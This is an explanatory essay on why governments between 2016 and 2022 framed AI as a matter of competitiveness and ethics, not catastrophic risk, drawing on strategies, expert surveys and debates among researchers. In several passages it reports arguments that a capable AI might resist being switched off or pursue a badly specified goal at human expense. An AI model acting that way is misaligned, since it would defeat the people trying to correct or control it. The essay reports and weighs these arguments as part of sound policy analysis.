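# Why governments framed AI as a matter of competitiveness and ethics, not catastrophic risk, before 2023

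## What governments said about AI from 2016 to 2022

Between 2016 and 2022, governments in North America, Europe and Asia published dozens of strategies, advisory reports and lists of principles for artificial intelligence (AI). Most of these documents described AI as a source of economic growth and national strength. Many also described it as a cause of biased decisions, lost privacy and lost jobs. Very few treated it as a possible cause of catastrophe, although well-known scientists and businessmen had publicly warned of one since 2014. Several governments changed course from 2023, including Britain, which hosted an international summit on AI safety that November.

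Why governments wrote about AI as they did before 2023 is a separate question from whether they were right to discount the danger. Officials can ignore a risk for respectable reasons or out of laziness, whether or not the risk is real.

### Frames and risks

Framing an issue means choosing what kind of problem to treat it as. That choice determines who handles the issue and which remedies they consider. If ministers see a technology as an industrial opportunity, the economics ministry takes charge and considers research grants and tax breaks. If they see it as a threat to civil rights, the work goes to lawyers and data-protection authorities.

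Two frames dominate official writing about AI in these years. In the competitiveness frame, AI is a source of growth, industrial advantage or national power that a country must not lose to rivals. This frame is older than the recent boom. *AI in the UK* (2018), by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, described the Alvey Programme of 1983, a £350 million British response to Japan's state-backed computing research. The programme's central aim was to make British computer firms more competitive, but it failed. In the ethics frame, AI matters for its present or near-term harms, such as bias, opacity, loss of privacy and lack of accountability.

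Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Existential risk, which includes human extinction, is the extreme case. Most warnings about these risks concerned machines that did not yet exist. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. Narrow AI does a particular kind of job, such as translating text or recognising faces. A superintelligence would be far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

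### The warning by 2015

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the fullest account of the danger in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a machine able to improve its own design might quickly pull ahead of humanity. Almost any goal would give such a machine reason to acquire resources and resist being switched off, so a mistake in specifying the goal could be fatal and impossible to correct. In the same year, the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that "full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race", a line quoted in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). Bill Gates, the founder of Microsoft, wondered why more people were not afraid. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

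In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called in an open letter for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial". Hawking and Musk signed it, and so did many AI researchers. The letter was mild, but the accompanying research agenda discussed how people might lose control of very capable systems. Newspapers covered the subject enough in those months that officials who read them probably knew about it.

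### The documents in order

The first major document, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, came from the White House's National Science and Technology Council in October 2016, after five public workshops and a call for comments that drew 161 responses. It begins with new markets and progress in health, education and energy, then moves to self-driving cars, drones, the workforce and fairness. It also describes catastrophe more clearly than most later documents did. Intelligent machines might design still more intelligent ones, in an "intelligence explosion" that would cost people control over their own future or, in the worst case, wipe them out. The discussion takes up less than a page. The council expected general AI to be decades away and thought that the right near-term policies were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. It concluded that such concerns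 "should not be the main driver of public policy for AI". That same month, a British House of Commons committee raised concerns about biased systems and asked for more study before any regulation.

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its AI plan in July 2017. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the opening pages describe AI as "a new focus of international competition" and "a new engine of economic development". The plan set a target for China to become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. It listed changes in employment, strain on the law, violations of privacy and difficulties in international relations as possible problems. It also called for AI to stay "safe, reliable, and controllable", and its chapter on laws and ethics included a commitment to study shared international problems "such as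 robot alienation and safety supervision". The chapter does not explain "robot alienation", which could be read as a fear of runaway machines but is only a brief mention in a long industrial plan.

Canada published the first national AI strategy in 2017. By December 2020 more than 30 other countries and regions had published their own, according to the AI Index (2021), an annual survey from Stanford University. *How the State Built This AI Moment*, a New Atlantis essay on governments as promoters of AI, describes several of these strategies. Canada wanted to spread AI across its economy and society, France wanted to lead Europe in research, and a German economics minister spoke of "getting the horse-power generated by research onto the roads".

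The House of Lords, the upper house of the British Parliament, appointed a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence to study the economic, ethical and social implications of AI. The committee's report, published in April 2018, opened with Britain's chance to be among the world's leaders and recommended a growth fund for small AI firms, more visas for skilled workers and five ethical principles. The committee mentioned superintelligence and a world without work, but set both aside in the same sentence, saying that the real opportunities and risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". It used "artificial intelligence" to mean narrow AI unless it said otherwise, because general AI had seen "little to no progress".

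The second was the European Union's strategy, set out in the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018). It opens by saying that AI "is not science fiction", meaning that AI was already in use in phones and cars. It then lists three aims, with competitiveness first. Europe must be competitive, and should raise public and private investment from an estimated €4–5 billion a year to at least €20 billion by the end of 2020. Second, workers must get new skills so that nobody is left behind. Third, the technology must rest on European values, since some uses raised questions about legal liability and "potentially biased decision-making". The aims do not mention catastrophic risk.

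In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Agence Europe's *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* (2019) reports that 42 countries signed, including the United States but not China. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists five principles, starting with inclusive growth and well-being. The others are human-centred values and fairness, transparency, safety, and accountability. The safety principle uses general product-safety language, asking that AI systems "do not pose unreasonable safety risk" in normal use, foreseeable misuse or other adverse conditions.

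By this point the competitiveness and ethics frames had more or less merged. The Commission had written that Europe's attention to values "creates a competitive edge". OECD governments spoke of turning trustworthiness into "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018), which announced the Lords report, presented ethics as the best way to get the economic benefit. Customers will not buy, and patients will not accept, a system that they think is rigged against them. Governments could therefore address bias and opacity as part of a growth strategy, which would have been much harder to do with the risk of human extinction.

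American writing on AI became more confrontational in 2021. Congress had set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and the *Preface* to the commission's final report lists what the law told it to examine, starting with national competitiveness and the means to keep a technological lead. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, wrote that the country was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They asked for $40 billion for research and wrote that "we must win" the competition with China. They feared that others would use AI as a weapon, through disinformation, cyber attacks and cheap drones. The letter does not mention loss of control over AI itself.

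The commission did address one catastrophic risk, nuclear war. *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (Klare, 2021) reported that the commission took up arms-control experts' advice on the danger that AI would speed up escalation, and on keeping humans in charge of nuclear decisions. Defence officials had worried about nuclear war for decades before they had machine-learning systems, which may be why the commission included it.

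In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the first attempt at a comprehensive AI law in a major jurisdiction. The New Atlantis notes that the Commission's stated main purpose was to make the public confident enough "to embrace AI-based solutions" and to encourage firms to develop them. The proposal sorted AI into four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable, mostly by use. Systems for screening job applicants or running critical infrastructure would face heavy obligations, while social scoring by governments would be banned. General-purpose AI, which has no single use, fell outside the original scope. Because a law organised by use had no obvious place for a system that is dangerous because of its general ability, catastrophic risk could be left out without anyone having to argue against it.

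Later in 2021, Britain's National AI Strategy set out a ten-year plan to make the country "a global AI superpower". Ritchie and colleagues find that its regulatory focus was mainly on bias, transparency and labour market disruption, though a section near the end proposed work on longer-term dangers. In July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out, the government asked regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks".

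### How complete the silence was

Several government bodies discussed extreme risks from AI in this period. The American council in 2016 and the Lords in 2018 described superintelligence but declined to build policy around it. The British strategy of 2021 included a section on the subject near the end, but the OECD's principles and the opening aims of the EU strategy didn't mention it. The American security commission gave serious attention to nuclear escalation. In 2019 Boris Johnson, then British prime minister, asked the United Nations whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". Ritchie and colleagues note that no immediate policy followed.

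There is good evidence that the warning reached Britain's Parliament through official channels as well as through the newspapers. The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018), a complaint about the Lords report published the day after it, mentions that Bostrom had testified to the committee. He did not go into the risks in his testimony, but his Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford sent written evidence that explicitly set out its long-term safety concerns. The committee even cited a report that the institute had produced with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and others, though it did so on the subject of fraudulent emails.

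The documents suggest that officials usually knew of catastrophic risk and set it aside, so ignorance does not generally explain how governments framed AI. The evidence for this is stronger for London and Washington than for Beijing and Brussels, whose strategies give little sign of what the drafters had read. A passing mention also shows only that an author had heard of an idea, not that they had met the best argument for it. And the eight or so prominent documents considered here don't cover all of the thirty-odd national strategies, though they come from the governments that others were most likely to copy.

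There are at least nine possible explanations, and several could be true together. One is that experts thought human-level AI was decades away, so governments could leave it to their successors. Another is that eminent AI researchers who dismissed superintelligence had influence with ministers. Critics of the technology industry blame its lobbying and its preference for voluntary ethics principles, while others point to scholars of AI ethics and fairness, who wanted attention for harms already under way. The ministries in charge of AI policy were also responsible for promoting growth and innovation. Officials may have wanted evidence about future machines that nobody could provide, and lacked specific measures to take, such as a licence or a ban. They may also have feared looking foolish. Voters showed little concern about AI catastrophe. Finally, many of the researchers, institutes and funders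 already working on AI risk before 2023 were wary of raising it with governments. Three kinds of evidence can help separate these explanations: comparisons between countries, the drafting of the EU's ethics guidelines in 2018–19, and governments' changes of course from 2023 to 2026.

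## Expert forecasts that human-level AI was decades away

The simplest explanation is that officials thought general AI was a long way off. They could accept that a superintelligence might be dangerous and still leave it out of their plans, because they already had biased software, drones and job losses to deal with. This fits the White House and House of Lords reports, which both mentioned superintelligence and then returned to nearer problems. Officials also gave this reason publicly at the time, which they did not do for most of the rival explanations.

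### What officials said about timing

The 2016 American report opens with a letter from John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the country's chief technology officer. They thought it "very unlikely" that machines would match human intelligence across the board within 20 years. The National Science and Technology Council, which wrote the report, described a "broad chasm" between narrow and general AI. It agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades". That consensus seems rather loose, since a footnote gives the range of expert opinion as "from 2030 to centuries from now". The council also used the footnote to explain why it distrusted early dates. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of the field, predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years.

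Obama took the same view in an interview with Wired magazine that year. *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, quotes the interview. Obama thought that general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats. He said it was prudent to look for benchmarks that would show general AI approaching. But if it was coming in "three decades, five decades, whatever the latest estimates are", then our children or grandchildren would "be able to see it coming and figure it out". Sven Koenig, responding to the White House's call for comments on behalf of the Association for Computing Machinery's AI group, also said that superintelligence was decades away and might never come.

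The Defense Department consulted JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the American government. In one of its four questions, the department cited the 2015 open letter and asked whether people could trust AI systems to do what we want. In *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), JASON replied that methods for checking AI systems were immature and that the department could help to improve them. The scientists saw "no present signs" of a revolution in general AI to match the one in narrow AI, and advised the department to keep its research on general AI modest. They wrote that talk of existential threats seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists.

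JASON had heard from at least one person who disagreed, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who was its last listed speaker. In 2014 he had joined Hawking in warning that the creation of AI might be the last great event in human history. The group's report is also less confident in one passage, about a photograph of a street musician. The scientists wrote that no machine could tell whether a passer-by was about to leave a tip, but that it was "by no means impossible" that existing methods would manage this, given enough data about human behaviour.

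### The expert surveys

Bostrom co-wrote the survey that the council cited, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). He and Müller approached 549 people in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies. They asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

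The council reported the middle figure, even odds by 2040, which was then 24 years away. That is only just compatible with "at least decades", and it is hard to reconcile with the covering letter, which called human-level AI "very unlikely" within 20 years. A straight line between the first two medians gives a chance of about 40% by 2036, the end of that period.

The council had reasons not to rely on the survey, whose predictions it called highly uncertain. Of the 170 replies, 72 came from people who had attended conferences on general AI that Bostrom's institute hosted in Oxford. These people were more likely than most to think general AI achievable. Müller and Bostrom also approached about 250 members of a Greek AI association, but only 10% replied. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, reviewed the early surveys and found only one group of respondents free of the main weaknesses: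 the 100 most-cited living AI researchers, whom Müller and Bostrom had approached separately. Twenty-nine of them replied. Their median forecasts were a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024 and a 50% chance by 2050, and the same straight-line method gives nearly 30% by 2036. This more credible sample still disagrees with the letter, but by less than the full survey does.

Later surveys gave more support to the official view. In 2016 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asked machine-learning researchers about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a stricter standard than Müller and Bostrom's "most professions". On the question most similar to those in earlier surveys, the median year by which researchers gave even odds of such machines was 2057, compared with medians between 2035 and 2050 in the earlier surveys. Oren Etzioni polled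 senior AI researchers the same year and also got sceptical answers.

AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022, writing to about 4,271 researchers who had published at two leading conferences and receiving 738 replies. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) combined the answers into a single forecast of 2059, compared with 2061 in the earlier survey. The central forecast therefore hardly moved while governments were writing their strategies. An official who looked it up in 2018 would have found a later date than the one the council had in 2016, and one who looked again in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, would have found no cause for alarm. These forecasts are the best evidence for the timelines explanation.

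Forecasts varied widely around the central date, though. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club*, a blog essay on the 2016 survey, pointed to a few dozen researchers who were certain that human-level AI would come before 2050. Its author had often heard the false claim that no serious researcher thought there was any chance of this, and officials probably heard it too.

### Why distance alone was not enough

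Suppose officials expected a catastrophe in 2046, 30 years after the American report. Economists discount a loss t years away by dividing it by (1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly discount rate. A loss 30 years away would count for about 41% of its full value at a 3% rate and about 13% at 7%.

Suppose the loss from human extinction is $100 trillion, an arbitrary figure and surely a low one. Even discounted at 7% a year, that is about $13 trillion today. If the chance of extinction is one in a hundred, the expected loss is $130 billion, over a hundred times the $1.1 billion that the American government spent on unclassified AI research in 2015. The two sums would be equal if the chance were about one in 12,000. Many philosophers would refuse to discount future deaths at all, which would make the loss larger still.

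A large expected loss justifies spending money now only if the spending lowers the risk. The value of acting early is closer to q × p × L / (1 + r)^t, where L is the size of the loss, p is its probability, q is the share of the danger that early action would remove and later action would not, r is the discount rate, and t is the number of years until the loss. At the higher rate, a thirty-year delay divides this value by about eight. That reduction alone doesn't explain why officials did almost nothing, so they must have believed that p or q was tiny.

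The survey that the council cited did not support a tiny probability of catastrophe. Müller and Bostrom also asked how human-level machines would affect humanity in the long run. On average, respondents gave an 18% chance of an outcome that the questionnaire described as "existential catastrophe", and the most-cited researchers gave 8%. In its paragraph on the survey, the council gave the dates but left out these answers. Officials who thought the chance was negligible must have had other grounds, such as the views of researchers who considered the idea of superintelligence confused.

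Long timelines could also have led ministers to ignore the risk entirely. Ministers don't reason with discount rates, and one who expects to leave office in three years may give no weight at all to what happens in 2046. The forecasts would then still be part of the explanation, but much of it would be the electoral calendar. This reasoning would also imply that governments neglect all distant problems, yet they plan for pensions and nuclear waste over longer periods, usually because some department has that job.

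### Whether later generations could act in time

Obama's remark about grandchildren implies that q is close to zero. If people in the 2040s can see general AI coming and deal with it, then nothing done in 2016 adds much. A sensible case for this is that people who can examine a real machine will know more about its faults than people guessing decades ahead, and early safety work may go into a design that nobody builds. JASON thought that deep learning, the method behind the boom in AI, might do little for general AI. Müller and Bostrom's respondents also expected some time between human-level machines and superintelligence, with median estimates of a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years and a 75% chance that it would follow within 30.

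The council also asked researchers what would show that general AI was near, and recommended that a group of officials watch for these milestones and report to senior leaders. The milestone researchers mentioned most often was transfer learning, in which a system applies what it has learned from one task to others. The council's example was a model that learns to translate English into Spanish and can then handle Chinese and French, or write poetry in Russian. ChatGPT could do all of this when it came out in November 2022, six years later. It learned these skills somewhat differently, by training on text in many languages at once, but the result was close enough to the milestone to count as a warning.

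The council also acknowledged that its plan might fail if competition made companies more secretive, because outsiders would then find progress harder to follow. It cited a review of past technology forecasts in which those looking more than ten years ahead were "rarely better than coin-flips". The council used this as a warning against forecasts of general AI, but it applies equally to the claim that general AI was very unlikely within 20 years.

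Noticing a problem in time also helps only if it can be fixed quickly. Ian Goodfellow, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the White House that machines would have to learn what their users value, and that public money could help researchers start on this early "rather than trying to react to serious problems after they occur". Bostrom's institute submitted four research topics that it called "shovel ready", including how to build a machine that does not resist interruption. The council recommended some research on longer-term risks, and MIRI called the result "very promising". Even so, the policy was little more than watching AI's progress and funding research. The council also argued that the right near-term policies were the same whether or not the fears were justified, a defence that does not depend on when human-level AI arrives.

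### The forecasts in 2026

Ten years after Obama's interview, forecasters disagree widely about when human-level AI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a standing panel in April and May. To count as general AI, a system on sale had to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction, put the date at 2047.

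The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects events to move much faster. In November, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that 2027 would probably bring an AI system that a company would prefer to the best human AI researchers working without AI. It gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows the work down. The main reason for them was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI itself had caused most of the speed-up.

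Differences of definition cannot explain a gap of more than 20 years. The panel answered before METR published its estimate, and some members may since have changed their minds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collected several such changes among prominent commentators, along with the objections of many sceptics. People with earlier dates have the better recent forecasting record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had greatly underestimated progress, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

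This casts doubt on the belief that somebody would see general AI coming, though it doesn't show that officials were insincere or careless in 2016. The AI Futures Project specializes in forecasting AI, yet as late as August its most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred in November. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, many of the officials who left the problem to later generations will still be working when general AI arrives.

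The panel's date poses a different problem for the timelines explanation. In 2026 the median expert put general AI 24 years away, as far off as the survey date the council had in 2016, though the 2026 forecast was for a more demanding kind of machine. Britain held its AI safety summit only 15 months after Grace had reported a forecast 37 years away. Many researchers brought their dates forward after ChatGPT, so timelines may partly explain the change in governments' approach. But Britain took up the subject in 2023 while the median forecast was still decades away, which makes it harder to believe that forecasts alone had held governments back before.

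## AI researchers who dismissed superintelligence and their weight in government advice

Officials who thought the chance of an AI catastrophe negligible could have got that idea from the AI researchers who advised them, though not from the expert surveys. Several prominent researchers among them thought that superintelligence was a confused idea and that talking about it did harm. On this explanation, governments consulted the profession, as they usually do on technical questions, and AI researchers told them not to worry.

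Telling a government that the danger rests on a misunderstanding differs from telling it that the danger is far off. A minister who believes that a real danger is forty years away has a reason to look again in ten, but she has no such reason if her advisers tell her the danger is a misunderstanding. The explanation also depends on who counted as an expert. Bostrom was a philosopher, Hawking a physicist and Musk a businessman, while the people who dismissed their warnings built AI systems for a living.

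### The sceptics' arguments

Many sceptics argued from the fact that each AI system could do only one job. Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, called such programs "idiot savants". Bundy (2017), in *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"*, thought that people misjudged them because every intelligent creature they had met before AI had some general intelligence. People therefore naturally assumed that a machine that played Go at world level could at least cope with driving a car. Grosz and Stone (2018), in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence*, likewise argued that driving a car and folding laundry need very different algorithms, and wrote that a general-purpose AI "remains science fiction". Rodney Brooks, a roboticist formerly at MIT, had argued in 2014 that malevolent AI was not worth worrying about for the next few hundred years.

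This was a fair description of AI in 2016 but a weaker prediction, because nobody had shown that systems would stay narrow. By the end of 2022, ChatGPT was doing many different tasks.

A second argument was that intelligence does not bring a desire for power. The technologist Ramez Naam collected researchers' views in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), starting with Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Etzioni thought the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy", when a program can be very good at solving problems and have no wishes of its own. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that humans want to dominate because they evolved to, and that machines have no such history.

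Those who worried about superintelligence replied that a machine could be dangerous without wanting power, simply by pursuing its goal. Nate Soares of MIRI told the White House in 2016 that the worry had little to do with machines becoming conscious and rebelling. In the excerpt that MIRI published, he wrote that systems "may pursue their programmed goals all too well". Stuart Russell gave the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which has a reason to stop people switching it off because it could not then fetch the coffee. LeCun answered that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards. He and Russell disagreed mainly about whether engineers would notice and correct a badly specified goal in time, and less about what such a goal could lead to.

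Sceptics also thought alarm was itself harmful. Some feared a backlash against the field. AI research had lost much of its funding in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, after researchers promised more than they could deliver, and many older researchers remembered at least the second of these "AI winters". Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and thought it distracted people from job losses. These concerns do not show that the risk is unreal, but they do give researchers a reason to play it down in public.

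### What the profession told the White House

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the largest AI society in the world, had more than 3,000 members when it answered the White House's call for comments in 2016. In its reply, which the White House published, the association wrote that most AI researchers were "skeptical about the prospects of 'superintelligent AI'" as Bostrom had described it. It pointed out that the other prominent people who had taken up the idea came from "non-AI disciplines". It also said that successes such as AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that had beaten a Go champion, had led people to believe falsely that machines already had general intelligence, and that the government should not curtail research because of "false perceptions of threat".

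The association did take other dangers seriously. It wanted public money for a new discipline of AI safety engineering, and it asked the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could keep control of them. But it regarded loss of control over AI as "no different" from loss of control over any other autonomous system. Bostrom's main argument was that a sufficiently capable machine would be different because it would work against the people trying to regain control.

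The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) complained that the media featured "celebrity non-experts". It warned that exaggerated belief in AI's powers would lead to disappointment and a backlash against research. It also asked officials to consult AI researchers and their professional organisations, naming itself and the AAAI, in any decision. Both societies may have been entirely sincere, but they had an interest in the outcome, since they asked for more federal research money in the same submissions.

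Six weeks after the consultation closed, Stanford University published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the first report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which is meant to review AI every five years for a century. Stone chaired the 17-member panel, which included Brooks and Etzioni. The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It said that nobody had built machines with long-term goals of their own or was likely to soon, and that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". It warned that poorly informed regulation that stifled innovation would be "a tragic mistake", and asked for more research on fairness, security, privacy and the effects of AI on society. Most of this was in keeping with the national strategies of the period.

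The committee that oversaw the study had asked the panel about life in a typical North American city up to 2030, which ruled out military uses and anything later. Grosz, who chaired that committee, and Stone later explained that the panel had deliberately given little weight to views it considered too optimistic or pessimistic. They also conceded that a rushed timetable had left the panel less diverse in field and geography than they wanted.

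Two critics objected immediately, in an article that gotcha! reposted. Russell agreed that AI was not an imminent threat but wondered if the panel was too optimistic. Max Tegmark, the physicist who led the Future of Life Institute, noted that some AI researchers thought the claim about superhuman robots was too pessimistic. An official who read only the summary would have been reassured and might easily have missed the word "imminent".

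### How the advice reached governments

Ed Felten, the deputy chief technology officer who announced the White House's AI initiative in May 2016, was a computer scientist from Princeton. He wrote in the announcement that AI was "confined to narrow, specific tasks" and nothing like the adaptable intelligence of humans. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, quoted this approvingly in his own submission. Felten wrote it before the White House had asked for comments, so the societies' comments cannot have persuaded him. More likely they confirmed what officials with his training already thought.

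The AAAI also helped to run one of the White House's workshops, which covered cities, the environment, health and public welfare (Computing Community Consortium, 2016). The White House held another workshop that June on safety and control.

Grosz and Stone believed that the Stanford report had helped to shape these workshops and the government reports that followed. The report is unlikely to have shaped the workshops, which were over before it came out on 1 September, although panel members may have shared their views earlier. It more plausibly influenced the October report. Stone's advice also reached Finland, whose prime minister invited him in February 2017 to speak at the announcement of a new national AI strategy.

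The American council read more than the sceptics' work. It cited Bostrom's survey and a MIRI paper on famous AI predictions, and it discussed *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in which researchers from Google and elsewhere set out ways that a machine might pursue its goal harmfully. Yet it took its view of general AI from private-sector experts. Bundy approved of the result, writing that the council "wisely ignores" the singularity, the idea that machines will overtake human intelligence and supplant us.

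In Britain the two sides often gave evidence to the same inquiries. UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2016) lists six witnesses at the House of Commons science committee's May 2016 hearing on robotics and AI, including Stephen Muggleton, who represented the AAAI, and Owen Cotton-Barratt, from Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. The institute also submitted joint written evidence with three other organisations that worked on existential risk, according to the House of Commons' *Oral evidence* (2016).

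The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence heard from Bostrom in its first session in 2017, alongside two computer scientists, Wendy Hall of Southampton and Michael Wooldridge of Oxford. In *Mike Wooldridge speaks on AI at The House of Lords*, Wooldridge attributed the interest in AI partly to "dire predictions made in the press" by well-known commentators. The session covered the first eight of at least 189 questions in the House of Lords' *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*. Later witnesses included lawyers, education specialists, the chip company NVIDIA and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science. The committee also visited DeepMind, whose founders had set out to build general AI.

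That July, two groups of parliamentarians had held a joint meeting on how to make AI safe for humans. According to the APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks*, the four speakers were Bostrom, Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson, and Felten, who had returned to Princeton by then.

### Etzioni's survey and the reply to it

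In September 2016, three weeks before the White House published its report, Etzioni offered figures to show that the experts agreed with him. The AAAI had sent a one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, senior researchers it honours for long service to the field. The question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results for the 80 who answered.

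| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, so he counted 74 of the 80 as not seeing superintelligence as a threat.

Russell was one of the 54. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), published in the same magazine, he and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that Etzioni had completely misread Russell's answer. They pointed out that the survey had not asked about danger. A person can think that superintelligence is 40 years away and also that it might kill everyone. Bostrom thought that the dates in his own survey were probably too early. Dafoe and Russell wrote that the magazine could just as well have reported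 that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. They compared Etzioni's reasoning to ignoring climate change because its worst effects are decades away.

Dafoe and Russell then cited Bostrom's survey of the most-cited researchers, which did ask about danger. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". Only 29 people replied, however, and those categories include outcomes well short of catastrophe. In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He stood by his own survey and added that the White House report had partly eased his worry about how the media presented Bostrom's work.

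Dafoe and Russell were right about what the survey shows, but one result does help the sceptics. Twenty fellows answered "never", which meant they thought superintelligence was impossible, rather than just distant. An official who listened to them would have had no reason to plan for it.

### Whether there was a consensus

The AAAI told the White House that most researchers were sceptical about the prospects of superintelligence. Only a few months earlier, three-quarters of the fellows who answered the AAAI's own survey had expected superintelligence to arrive eventually. The AAAI's claim is defensible only if "prospects" means prospects within a few decades.

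Leading researchers also dissented publicly. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* answered Naam's list of sceptics with a list of professors and senior industry scientists who took the risk seriously. They included Russell, who had co-written the standard AI textbook, so the concern was not confined to celebrities without expertise in AI.

AI Impacts' 2016 survey gives a better picture of ordinary researchers. Respondents read Russell's argument that a highly capable machine with the wrong goal would be dangerous, and only 11% said this was not a real problem. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. But 63% considered work on the problem Russell described less valuable at the time than work on other problems in the field, and about 8% considered it more valuable. An official who read the AAAI's submission would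 have learned that researchers had other priorities without learning that many of them saw some chance of disaster.

Researchers who build AI systems may also have known little about the arguments about superintelligence. Even in 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts, found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the term for Bostrom's point that a machine with almost any goal would resist being switched off.

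British officials heard from Bostrom and his colleagues at least as often as the number of people in the field who shared their views would justify. In Washington, several organisations worried about extreme risks sent submissions, and the council read some of their work. The sceptics prevailed because officials gave more weight to a professional society than to a philosopher, not because their opponents were excluded. Giving a society more weight is reasonable when it reports its members' views accurately.

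Governments did not follow AI researchers on everything. The council backed their request for more spending on basic research. The AAAI had also asked it to consider limits on the speed or scale of automated decisions, but Bundy's summary of the council's 23 recommendations includes none. The researchers' scepticism seems to have made it easier for officials to do what they already preferred. If deference were the whole explanation, officials should have given the request for limits some weight too.

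### Changes of mind since 2023

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. He had previously thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but had changed his mind. Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field, had signed a public call in March for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May both men signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". Britain held its AI safety summit six months later. This timing is what we would expect if governments had been deferring to AI researchers, although ministers had also seen ChatGPT by then.

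Hinton mainly changed his mind about when human-level AI would arrive. In 2015 he told the *New Yorker* that he did not expect it before 2070 and was not hopeful about what would follow. He had never dismissed the danger as incoherent, so his reversal supports the timelines explanation at least as much as this one.

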